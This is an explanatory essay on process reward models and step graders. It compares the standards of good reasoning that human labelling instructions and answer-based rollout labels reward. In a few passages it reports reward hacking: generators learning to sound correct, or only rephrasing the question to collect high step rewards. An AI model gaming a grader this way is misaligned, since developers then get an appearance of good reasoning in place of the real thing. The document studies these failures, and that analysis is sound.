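# Whose standard of good reasoning do process reward models and step graders encode?

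## What does a step grader do, and what could "good reasoning" mean to it?

A step grader is a person or system that scores the individual steps of an AI model's written reasoning, such as the working a large language model writes out before answering a hard question in mathematics, programming or medicine. Developers use the scores to choose between several attempts, to steer the model while it writes, or to train it. Every score depends on some standard for what makes a step good. A step might count as good because it follows logically from what came before, because it leads to the right answer, or because a competent doctor would have done the same. The makers of a grader rarely say which standard they have adopted, and the scores may reflect a different one in practice.

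### Traces, steps and reward models

A model's reasoning trace is the text in which it works towards an answer, and a step grader must judge the reasoning from this text alone. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) value traces because an outsider can inspect, check and reuse the intermediate steps. They also warn that a trace may not reflect the information the model actually relied on.

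Developers have to choose where one step ends and the next begins, because nothing in the text fixes it. Many cut at line breaks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists other choices: some systems score every token (a word or fragment of a word), some merge neighbouring steps, and one places the cuts according to the model's confidence. The choice affects the grades. A long step with a slip in the middle is wrong as a whole, but if it is cut into three, two of the resulting steps may be correct and only one wrong.

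Two kinds of model do most of the automatic scoring. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution reaches the right final answer. It is trained on finished solutions, each labelled right or wrong, and the usual training method copies that label onto every token. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this training does not capture errors of reasoning. A solution that makes two mistakes but still reaches the right answer is labelled "right" at every token. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. In the common version, each step is labelled 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and training pushes the PRM's predicted probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps, towards that label. Some PRMs add a "neutral" label for steps that are neither.

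A PRM and an ORM can be nearly identical apart from their labels, so the source of the step labels matters a great deal. People can read the trace and mark each step, as they did for PRM800K, a large public set of human step labels. Developers can also derive labels from final answers, by taking a solution up to a given step and having a model finish it several times. Each completion, run through to a final answer, is a rollout. If six of eight rollouts reach the right answer, the step gets a label of 0.75 without anyone reading the step. A third source is an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade reasoning or trained to write a critique of it. The judge may supply labels for training a PRM, or it may do the grading itself. Some developers combine these sources. Liu and colleagues describe one method that sets labels by consensus between an AI judge and rollouts.

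### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a step grader is best-of-N, in which a developer samples N solutions to the same problem and keeps the one that the grader scores highest. With a PRM, the developer must first combine each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.95, while solution B has 0.75 four times. Solution A wins on the average, the product and the last step's score. Solution B wins on the lowest score, which a developer might use on the view that a solution is only as good as its worst step. All four methods are in use, and Liu and colleagues report evidence that the best one may depend on the design of the PRM. A developer can therefore introduce a standard of good reasoning when choosing how to combine scores, long after the labelling is finished.

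Search uses the scores earlier, while the solution is still being written. The generator, the model that writes the reasoning, proposes several possible next steps, and the search program keeps those with the best scores. Greedy search keeps one. Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions and discards the rest, while tree-search methods can return to a branch they had left. A permanently discarded step is never developed further, even if it would have proved useful, so a grader that gives exploratory steps low scores will cut off exploration.

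Unlike best-of-N and search, reinforcement learning changes the generator, by making outputs that receive a high reward more likely. An ORM gives one reward at the end, while a PRM can give one after every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one form, in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct. A step rated 0.9 then receives about −0.1, and a step rated 0.1 receives about −2.3. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, a long trace tends to end up with a lower total reward than a short one. Unless the developer corrects for length, this formula favours short traces regardless of whether the labellers preferred them.

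In the evidence Liu and colleagues gathered, PRMs often do better than ORMs at selection and search on multi-step problems if reliable step scores exist. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where rewards for the final answer can outperform them. PRMs can also suffer severe reward hacking there, in which the generator finds text that scores well without being good.

### Five standards a grader could apply

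The logician's standard is deductive validity, which a step meets if it cannot be false while the premises it rests on are true. The premises need not actually be true. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but not sound, because soundness also requires true premises. Work on AI uses these terms more loosely. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context, so the toaster argument would fail there. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid if its steps are correct under the rules of the problem's domain and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. In medicine those would presumably be the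 rules of medicine, which a logician would not recognise as rules of validity.

*Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two core norms of probabilistic coherence, which applies to degrees of belief. At any one time, a person's degrees of belief must obey the probability axioms, so none is negative and those for a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. When new evidence arrives, the person must lower the possibilities it rules out to zero and raise the others by a common factor until they again add up to 1, as Bayes' rule describes. Someone who is 75% sure of a claim and 30% sure of its negation breaks the axioms, and a bookmaker can exploit the mistake. That person would pay \$75 for a bet that returns \$100 if the claim is true and \$30 for a bet that returns \$100 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so the person loses \$5 either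 way. The two norms leave the starting beliefs largely open, so two people can satisfy both and still disagree.

Ecological rationality, a term from the psychology of judgement, is the standard by which a method of reasoning is good if it succeeds in the environment where people use it, given the time and effort it takes. A rule of thumb can meet this standard even if it ignores most of the available information, and a flawless calculation can fail it by taking too long. Because the standard applies to methods over many cases, grading a single step this way means treating the step as an instance of a habit and asking how well that habit works in the cases the reasoner is likely to meet.

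A disciplinary convention is a rule in a field, such as law or medicine, about how practitioners must reach and justify conclusions. For example, a court may refuse to consider a true and relevant fact because of how the police obtained it. A verdict based on that fact could be right about the defendant but badly reasoned by the court's own rules.

Utility, finally, is how much a step helps to reach the right final answer, whether or not the step itself is correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explicitly defines a step's quality this way, as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the problem and everything written so far. *SPRM* (2026) instead credits a step with its marginal contribution, the difference it makes to the outcome. The two definitions give different scores to padding, such as an idle remark just after a decisive insight. The remark scores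 high on probability of success, because the insight has already secured the answer, but close to zero on marginal contribution.

### One step, five grades

Suppose that a condition affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive in 9% of healthy people. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, use these figures for breast cancer and mammograms, and work them through with whole people in place of percentages. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the condition and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who do not have it, about 89 test positive as well. So 9 of about 98 positive results are true:

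$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.09} \approx 9\%$$

Most people find this surprising, and even medical students often get it wrong. Only about a third of the 577 medical students in the study could solve a problem of this kind when it used percentages, compared with 68% when a similar problem used counts. Human graders may well make the same mistake.

Now take a reasoning trace that contains the step "The test is positive, so order a confirmatory test."

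As written, the step is deductively invalid, because the test could be positive and a second test could still be a bad idea. "Order a test" is also an instruction, which can't be true or false, so the grader has to read it as "the doctor ought to order a test". A charitable grader could then add a missing premise, that a doctor ought to confirm every positive result, and the step would become valid. Its soundness would depend on whether that premise is true, which logic cannot settle. Someone has to decide how much a grader may fill in for the writer, and logicians disagree about when an argument contains unstated premises.

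A grader who checks for probabilistic coherence finds no error in the step, because it expresses no degree of belief. Given the figures, the grader would fail "The test is positive, so she probably has the condition" but pass "The test is positive, so the chance is now about 9%." But a degree of belief alone doesn't settle what to do. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains the usual medical analysis, which sets two cut-offs for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor rules the disease out, above the higher one the doctor treats at once, and a further test is worthwhile only between them. The cut-offs depend on the benefits and harms of treatment as well as the accuracy of the test, so a 9% chance could be above or below either one.

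By the ecological standard, whether a habit of confirming positives is good reasoning depends on the patients. In the population above, it protects about 89 healthy people in every 1,000 from treatment they do not need, and it requires 98 second tests. If half the people tested had the condition, the same test would give 450 true positives and 45 false ones, so a positive result would mean about a 91% chance of having the condition, and the second test would add much less. Something similar happens in practice. *Decision tree prediction of saline infusion test outcomes in suspected primary aldosteronism*, a study of a hormonal disorder, identified a group of patients of whom about 96% went on to test positive on the confirmatory test, and suggests that the test may add little for such carefully selected patients. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* states the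 general principle that a test has a cost and makes sense only if its result may change the decision.

By medical convention, the step is correct and close to obligatory. The purpose of a screening test, according to *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, is to pick out the people who should have further tests. It is not a diagnosis. The British health service's guide *NHS screening explained* compares screening to a sieve, with the provider offering further tests to the people who remain in it. A strict grader might object to the word "order", because the guide describes tests as something the provider offers and screening as a personal choice. That objection would not follow from logic or probability theory.

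A step's utility depends on the question. If the question was "What should the doctor do next?" and the answer key reads "a confirmatory test", the step nearly completes the solution, and nearly every rollout from it will succeed. If the question was "How likely is it that the patient has the condition?", the step brings the solution no closer to the answer of 9% and may lead the generator to discuss biopsies instead. The same step would get a high label in one dataset and a mediocre one in the other, even though it is equally true and equally good medicine in both.

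### The stated standard and the rewarded standard

A grader's makers state their standard of good reasoning in their instructions, prompts and definitions, but the labels may reward a different one. Finding out which standard the labels reward requires looking at how they were produced and which steps received high labels.

The name "process reward model" (PRM) doesn't specify what the grader does or what it counts as good reasoning. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines a PRM as a model that judges whether each step is correct, and notes in a footnote that other authors use the term for a model that estimates the chance of eventual success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines the two meanings, describing a PRM that estimates whether a step is "useful or correct", although its formula mentions only correctness.

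Developers can also unintentionally reward a different standard from the one they state. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats correctness as an intrinsic property of a step, and points out that labels from rollouts measure something else. A wrong step can get a good label if the generator repairs it later, and a correct step can get a bad label if the generator makes a mistake afterwards. A team that uses rollout labels to grade correctness therefore mostly grades utility. Even good labels do not fully solve the problem, because a PRM has to generalise from them to new text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a PRM may learn to reward plausible-looking steps over valid ones, and that the generator may then learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

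In the positive test example, the grading instructions and the labels could differ widely. A company might have doctors write the instructions but, to save money, compute the labels from rollouts on exam questions whose answer key is a percentage. The instructions would describe good medical practice, but a step would get a higher label if it made the generator more likely to write "9%". A bare line of arithmetic would then score higher than advice to confirm the result, and nobody could tell this from reading the instructions.

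## What were the human graders told to reward?

Later projects have borrowed heavily from two sets of labelling instructions. DeepMind published one in 2022 and OpenAI published the other soon afterwards, so anyone can compare the standards they stated with the labels their graders gave.

### The first "major mistake"

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed each annotator a grade-school word problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step that contained a "major mistake". A step qualified if its information was incorrect, or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it.

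The definition tests both whether a step is true and whether the solution can recover from it, and the two tests can give different results. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found six masks a day, wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. The remark about days did not harm the solution, so it counts as a mistake only because it is false.

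In another problem, a bird flies 300 miles south, 36 miles north and then 110 miles south, and the question is how far apart its two homes are. The model added the three figures and wrote that the bird travels 446 miles to get from one home to the other. This is true of the flight, though the homes are 374 miles apart, and a solver could still get the right answer by subtracting the northward leg twice. A literal-minded grader would therefore pass the step and fail only the final line, "446", but most teachers would say the solution went wrong at the addition.

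Strictly, a true statement cannot make the right answer unreachable, so the recoverability test matters mainly for steps that are neither true nor false, such as choosing a method or ignoring one of the figures. The test resembles utility, but it concerns whether any solver could still reach the right answer, whereas a label from rollouts reflects how likely one particular generator is to reach it.

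The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) used almost the same definition as DeepMind's, but with incorrect "reasoning" in place of incorrect information. Because of this change, a true conclusion reached by a bad inference fails that part of AutoPRM's definition, though it would pass the same part of DeepMind's.

The reference solution may also have biased the grading. At first, Uesato and colleagues also asked annotators to write a corrected version of the mistaken step. They dropped this partly because annotators would stay too close to the reference solution, even where the model had used a different but valid approach.

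### Great, Okay and Bad

OpenAI's team chose harder problems and a more elaborate standard. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had labellers grade solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. The team then removed quality checks and unfinished work, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions as the training set of PRM800K. About 5% of these labels came from a trial phase, and the rest came from a second phase with its own written instructions.

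In those instructions, OpenAI asked labellers to mark each step Great, Okay or Bad, which the dataset records as +1, 0 and −1. A Great step had to contain no errors, fit the steps before it, and be something a labeller could confirm in about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if rusty in that branch of mathematics. It also had to be insightful, meaning a reasonable thing that "a smart human might try", even if the attempt later failed. OpenAI required only final answers to follow clearly from the rest of the reasoning. For other steps, deductive validity was covered only by the looser requirement that the step fit those before it.

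Labellers could use a calculator or quickly look up an identity, but the time limit meant they had to grade a step Bad if checking it needed pencil and paper or if it relied on an obscure theorem. OpenAI reasoned that the solver had not explained such a step well enough. A true and validly derived step could therefore get the same grade as a false one because it left too much work to the reader. The solver could often have avoided this by breaking the step into smaller ones, so the rule favours reasoning in small steps. The grade also depends on the labeller's expertise, since a number theorist can confirm some steps in 30 seconds that a physicist cannot.

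There is a case for grading a step Bad when it takes too much effort to verify. Labellers can't reliably grade a step they can't check, and people need to follow reasoning to supervise it. Lightman and colleagues say step grading has a safety advantage because it encourages models to follow "a process endorsed by humans". *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects, also adopted the criteria almost unchanged, including this rule.

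Labellers gave Okay to steps that were true, checkable and fitting but added nothing, such as a restatement of the problem, a complaint that it was hard, or "Great job!" OpenAI's worked example asks for the last digit of $2^{10000}$. A solver might list the powers of 2 and notice that their last digits repeat every four powers, as 2, 4, 8, 6. Since 10,000 is a multiple of 4, the answer is 6. OpenAI told labellers to mark the early lines of the list Great, because they help to reveal the pattern, and to switch to Okay at a point of their choosing between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$ if the solver was still listing. The later lines are just as true, but they get a lower grade because a competent solver would have moved on by then.

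Another example, the equation $x^2+x=0$, is about completeness. The solver rewrites it as $x(x+1)=0$, which earns the top grade. The solver then notes that if $x$ is not 0, dividing by $x$ gives $x+1=0$. This is correct, but OpenAI allowed either Great or Okay, since the line may leave the reader unsure about the case $x=0$. The final answer, $x=-1$, is Bad. It's true that −1 solves the equation, but 0 does too, and the answer breaks the school convention that "solve" means "find every solution". If the task is instead to prove that the solutions are integers, stopping at −1 is also Bad, but there the fault is purely logical, because a proof about all the solutions has to cover all of them. Adding that 0 is an integer too repairs the proof.

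OpenAI's public repository for the dataset includes a real labelled trace for the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The model restates the goal, then proposes to factor both numbers into primes and look for the common ones. Next it writes that $200{,}000 = 2^5\cdot 10^4 = 2^9\cdot 5^4$, which is wrong, because 200,000 is $2^6\cdot 5^5$. The labeller marked these three steps 0, 0 and −1. The second 0 is odd, because factoring into primes solves the problem and a smart human might well try it. This labeller treated the proposal as adding nothing, but another could have marked it Great under the same instructions. OpenAI expected such borderline cases and told labellers that they need not be fully systematic about them.

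Lightman and colleagues define their middle grade, "neutral", in two different ways. In the main text of their paper, it marks ambiguity, for instance when a step is subtly misleading, or is a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. In Appendix D, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress. An accurate restatement of the problem is therefore neutral under the appendix's definition, though it is not ambiguous. A subtly misleading step is neutral under the main text's definition but arguably negative under the appendix's, since it is hardly reasonable or appropriate. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) gives a third definition, a step that neither contributes meaningfully nor detracts. These differences matter because Lightman and colleagues let developers count neutral steps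 as either positive or negative when scoring. Counting them as negative penalises true remarks that make no progress, while counting them as positive may reward misleading ones.

### Stopping at the first error

In OpenAI's second phase, labellers stopped grading a solution at its first Bad step, though they also graded some alternatives to that step. In the trace about 20!, this left 13 later steps ungraded. Of these, 11 are true, including the whole factorisation of 20!, which does not depend on the mistake about 200,000.

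Lightman and colleagues chose first-error labelling for two reasons unrelated to what good reasoning is. They wanted a clean comparison between grading steps and grading answers. For a correct solution, both methods give the same information, and for an incorrect one, first-error labels add only the location of the first mistake. They also wanted to limit the graders' work. Without an answer key, someone checking whether a solution is correct is already looking for its first mistake, so marking it takes little extra work.

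The rule to stop grading at a mistake fits poorly with the rest of the instructions. OpenAI told labellers that a Great step might point out an earlier mistake, and that the AI should learn to recover from attempts that don't work out. But labellers who noticed a mistake didn't grade the steps after it, so the dataset contains little evidence about what a good recovery looks like.

Other teams grade the later steps differently, and they would disagree about the trace on 20!. Uesato and colleagues mark everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, because their label records whether all the steps so far are correct. They would therefore mark the 11 true steps as incorrect. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, fails a later step only if it contains its own mistake or derives from an earlier mistake. Under that rule, the factorisation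 of 20! would pass, but the last two lines would fail because they use the wrong power of 2. A logician who asked only whether each step follows from its premises would pass those two lines as well. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) treats the correctness of a logical step as undefined once an earlier logical step has failed.

### Who set the standard?

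A small group of researchers set OpenAI's standard, and other people applied it. In the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) described the labellers as mostly PhD students in mathematics and physics who wanted a job like a teaching assistant's with slightly better pay. Before the second phase, each had to grade 30 test solutions in which the researchers had already marked the steps one could reasonably call incorrect. OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with these "gold labels" at least 75% of the time. It mixed further test problems into the work, removed labellers whose results fell too far, and prepared teaching material on common mistakes. Under this system, a different but defensible judgment of a step counted as an error. DeepMind screened candidates in a similar way, requiring them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four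 solutions on which three of the researchers agreed, and 21 of 91 candidates joined the pool.

The choice of problems narrowed the standard further. MATH covers pre-algebra to simple calculus, and every problem has a checkable answer. Graders of these solutions don't have to judge whether a source is trustworthy or whether a guess is stated with the right amount of doubt.

Lightman and colleagues also showed labellers the correct final answer, because it can help them clear up their own misunderstandings, but withheld reference solutions so as not to bias them towards one path. They preferred to show solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase ended correctly. Labellers therefore usually knew from the start that a solution contained a mistake and had to find it. This may have made them harsher on a debatable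 step than they would have been in a solution that reached the right answer.

In his talk, Lightman described the goal as reasoning "that humans like" at every step. The preferences that counted were those of a few researchers and the graduate students who agreed with them. Their standard looks most like that of a teaching assistant grading exams, who wants the work to be correct, complete, easy to follow and sensibly paced.

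### Where graders disagree

Screening secures agreement on obvious errors, but much less on subtle ones. When DeepMind's annotators looked for the first mistake in training solutions, they agreed 92% of the time. For the evaluation they judged only solutions that had reached the right answer, and on whether the whole trace was correct they agreed 87% of the time. The drop looks small until one allows for chance, as Cohen's kappa does:

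$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the evaluation, Uesato and colleagues report a kappa of 0.34, which implies that $p_e$ was about 0.80. Most of the traces were fine, so two annotators who usually answered "correct" would have agreed on about 80% of them without reading closely. For the training solutions, kappa was 0.915. That figure is a little inflated because the team had already removed the four annotators who disagreed most with the others. It also isn't directly comparable with 0.34, because picking out one step is a different task from passing or failing a whole trace. Uesato and colleagues still think the difference is real, because a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a fairly clear-cut mistake, whereas a flaw in a solution with the right answer can be hard to pin down.

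The raters disagreed enough to make Uesato and colleagues' measurements imprecise. Their trace error rate is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one faulty step, averaged over raters. They also give a range. The low end counts a solution as faulty only if both raters found an error, and the high end counts it if either did. For a model trained only on final answers, the average is 19.8% and the range is 7.9% to 31.7%. For their best model, the average is 3.4% and the range is 0% to 6.8%, so the two raters never both found an error in the same solution. In one case, an annotator failed a solution about starfish because of a blank line before the answer, though Uesato and colleagues would have passed it.

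Annotators agree less on harder problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) covers problems from grade-school to olympiad level. The first three annotators all chose the same first error in 66.7% of flawed solutions in the easiest set and 47.8% in the hardest. For solutions without an error, the corresponding figures were 95.9% and 80.1%.

Jacovi and colleagues recorded what graders disagree about in REVEAL, a dataset of models' answers to general-knowledge questions, usually with five annotators for each step. They separated steps that bring in facts, which annotators checked against Wikipedia, from steps that draw inferences. When judging an inference, annotators had to assume that the stated facts were true. For example, if an answer states that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, the inference that Texas has more people is logically correct, even though the figure for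 Texas is wrong. Graders following OpenAI's instructions would have stopped at the false figure.

The annotators did not agree closely despite this clean division. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, they reached 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label chosen by three or more of the five annotators. Jacovi and colleagues categorised the difficulties in these steps by hand, sometimes assigning several to one step. Among 199 factual steps, the most common were the use of general world knowledge (26%) and the definitions of the labels (24%), followed by specialised knowledge and insufficient hedging (13% each). Among 52 logical steps, the most common were calculations and units (42%), unclear references or standards (31%), an invalid inference in an earlier step (29%) and disputes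 over relevance (23%).

Some of this disagreement comes from difficult arithmetic or vague writing, which more careful graders might overcome. Much of it concerns the standard itself: how much general knowledge a grader may bring in, how heavily a claim must be hedged, and how to grade a step that comes after a failed one. Jacovi and colleagues think better instructions could reduce some of the disagreement, and their own wording may have contributed to it. They define a logical step as correct if a reader can infer it from the previous steps, but in the questionnaire they asked graders whether the inference was "consistent with the previous steps". Almost any unrelated remark is consistent with the previous steps, even though very few can be inferred from them.

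### What experts have changed

Studies differed in whether they used experts as graders. *ROSCOE* (2022), a set of measures for step-by-step reasoning, found that anonymous crowd workers struggled to label errors accurately, even at average pay above \$30 an hour, so it used five experts instead. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) used annotators with no expertise in the subject, who followed guidelines and OpenAI's first-error rule.

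Since 2025 several teams have used specialists as graders, and the standard has shifted too. Most of the annotators for *Hard2Verify* had an advanced graduate education in mathematics. Pandit and colleagues gave them the official solutions to 80 olympiad-level problems and asked them to grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions written by models. A step had to be correct and sufficiently supported, so "X follows from Y" got no credit if the solver had not justified Y. The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step including all rounds of review. OpenAI's labellers were supposed to fail any step they could not confirm in about 30 seconds. That rule could have failed many sound steps in olympiad proofs, and Pandit and colleagues' graders judged the quality of the justification instead.

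The graders for *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) marked mathematical traces on a ten-point scale. They gave up to seven points for covering the steps of a reference solution and three for the right answer, and deducted points for faults such as repetition. A trace that covers three of five reference steps gets 4.2 points for process. A correct solution that takes a different route could lose most of the seven points. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid this bias.

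In software, the experts who grade sometimes also write the grading rules. For *TrajAudit* (2026), which concerns failures of AI coding agents, three specialists drafted the grading guideline, and two of them graded the whole dataset. They decided that an agent makes an error only when it settles on a flawed direction, so exploring wrong hypotheses does not count as an error.

Expert graders still disagree. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians agreed on 84.71% of 5,763 step labels, with a kappa of 0.691. They were reviewing error labels that a system had already proposed, which probably raised the agreement, since two physicians who accepted the same proposal ended up with the same labels. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, three annotators marked the first error in each solution. *LSR-Ben* kept only the labels with majority support and discarded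 about 15% of the data during annotation. Jacovi and colleagues published their contested answers as a separate set, but they also left that set out when testing automatic graders. A step grader can therefore score well on such benchmarks however it labels the steps that experts disagreed about.

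## What standard is encoded when steps are judged by the final answer?

Human step labels are slow and expensive to collect. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) computed step labels from an answer key instead, and many developers have since followed their method. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", reasoning that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded outcome, so a step that can lead to one is good. But their definition replaces "well-founded" with "correct", and a lucky guess can be correct without being well-founded.

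### From an answer key to a step label

To label step $t$ of a solution to a problem $x$ with a known answer $a^*$, the developer has a model called the completer run $K$ rollouts from that step. If they end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, the developer can compute two kinds of label. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one of them does:

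$$\text{soft}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*] \qquad\qquad \text{hard}_t = \max_{k}\ \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

The developer repeats this for every step and trains a PRM to predict the labels from the text alone, so the PRM can grade solutions to new problems without an answer key. Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step to label about 440,000 solutions to problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained their PRM on the hard labels.

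The soft label is an estimate of the success probability of everything written so far:

$$q_\mu(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) = \Pr(\text{completer } \mu \text{ reaches } a^* \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The completer $\mu$ is part of the definition, so the same text can have a different success probability with a different completer.

In one of OpenAI's labelled traces, a solver looking for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000 wrongly states that $200{,}000 = 2^9\cdot 5^4$. The right answer is 40,000. Suppose a completer continues from that step eight times. In five rollouts it carries the mistake through to 320,000, which cannot be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger. In the other three it factorises 200,000 again and gets 40,000. Because three of the eight rollouts reach the right answer, the false step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1.

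Suppose another solver starts with Euclid's algorithm and writes that the answer equals the greatest common factor of 200,000 and the remainder when 20! is divided by 200,000. This is true and nearly finishes the problem, since the remainder is 40,000. But a completer that tries to multiply out 20!, a 19-digit number, may well make a mistake. If it does so in all eight rollouts, the true step gets 0 on both labels.

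Both kinds of error occur in practice. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, give an example of a completer that recovers from an obvious mistake. They also ran rollouts from 1,000 steps that people had labelled for PRM800K, and some of the steps people had marked wrong still led to right answers. They suggest that some correct steps slightly reduce the chance of success because the reasoning is unconventional. A correct step can therefore get a lower answer-based label because the completer isn't used to the approach.

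Extra rollouts make the soft label more accurate but also let more false steps get a hard label of 1. If a completer succeeds from a given point with probability $q$, the chance of a hard label of 1 with $K$ rollouts is $1-(1-q)^K$. A false step from which the completer still reaches the right answer one time in twenty would pass 19% of the time with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four rollouts but less often with more. They suspected that false steps were passing. With few rollouts, however, a true step from which the completer rarely reaches the right answer will usually fail.

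### Rewarding the change

A step can have a high success probability only because the steps before it were good. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore reward the change that a step makes:

$$\text{progress}_t = q_\mu(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) - q_\mu(x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Suppose that just before each of the two steps about 20!, the completer would have succeeded in five of eight rollouts. The false factorisation then scores 0.375 − 0.625 = −0.25, so this method penalises a mistake that hard labelling marked as correct. The true step scores even lower, at −0.625. Sun and colleagues instead divide the success probability after a step by the success probability from the bare problem, and pass the step if the ratio is above 0.5. If the completer also solves the bare problem five times in eight, the false step passes with a ratio of 0.6. This calculation ignores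 their weighting of rollouts by likelihood.

Setlur and colleagues argue on practical grounds for rewarding progress, meaning the change a step makes in the chance of success. In one of their examples, a candidate step lowers that chance by 0.05 from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. Beam search on success probabilities keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. They also argue that step rewards should not mainly measure correctness, because a model may need "simpler, repetitive, and even incorrect steps" to find an answer.

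Over a finished solution of $T$ steps, the progress scores add up to the last success probability minus the first:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{progress}_t = q_\mu(x, s_1, \dots, s_T) - q_\mu(x)$$

Once a solution gives its final answer, the first term on the right is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Progress scores only divide this credit among the steps, so all solutions that reach the correct answer to a problem get the same total, whether the solver argued carefully or made two mistakes that cancelled out.

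The completer needs to be a different model from the generator. Setlur and colleagues show that if they are the same, adding progress rewards to reinforcement learning gives the same updates as rewarding final answers alone. Very strong and very weak completers are also no use for separating good steps from bad, because they succeed from almost every step or almost none. The best completer was sometimes weaker than the generator. In search, a 9-billion-parameter model was a better completer for a 27-billion-parameter generator than the generator itself.

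With a well-chosen completer, search was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to pick finished solutions, and reinforcement learning was over 6% more accurate than training with an ORM. But when Setlur and colleagues used strong completers' probability of success as the reward in reinforcement learning, the trained models only rephrased the question. A strong completer can solve a rephrased problem as easily as the original, so every rephrasing earned a high reward, whereas OpenAI's human labellers would have marked it only Okay.

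### Whose standard is it?

Answer-based labels can be assigned without anyone reading the steps. The people who wrote the answer key decide which final answer is correct, and the abilities of the completer, the model that finishes the solution from a given step, determine which steps appear likely to lead to that answer. A step therefore counts as good if it helps a particular model solve a particular set of problems, which must have answers a program can check.

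Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced labels closer to the human ones. Labels were much worse when the completer's training data left out the questions used in the test, so the researchers concluded that a completer should be trained on the questions beforehand. This helped on grade-school problems, but a completer trained well on a question may reach the answer regardless of whether the step is correct.

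Developers choose the completer, the number of rollouts and the problems. But they usually choose a completer because it is capable or takes little compute to run, and Setlur and colleagues choose one because its rewards improve the generator. None of these reasons concerns whether the completer's habits are a good model of reasoning. Those habits came from its training data, and nobody adopted them as a standard.

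Answer-based labels look a little like ecological rationality, since both judge reasoning by whether it succeeds. But the labels measure success on a training set, which may differ from the problems the model later faces. They also don't account for effort, so a step gets the same label whether the completer needs two more lines or two more pages.

### The Qwen team's comparison

*ProcessBench* tests how well a grader finds mistakes. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the grader must identify the first wrong step or mark the solution as error-free. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions ($a$) and its accuracy on error-free ones ($b$), $F_1 = 2ab/(a+b)$, so a grader that passes every solution scores zero.

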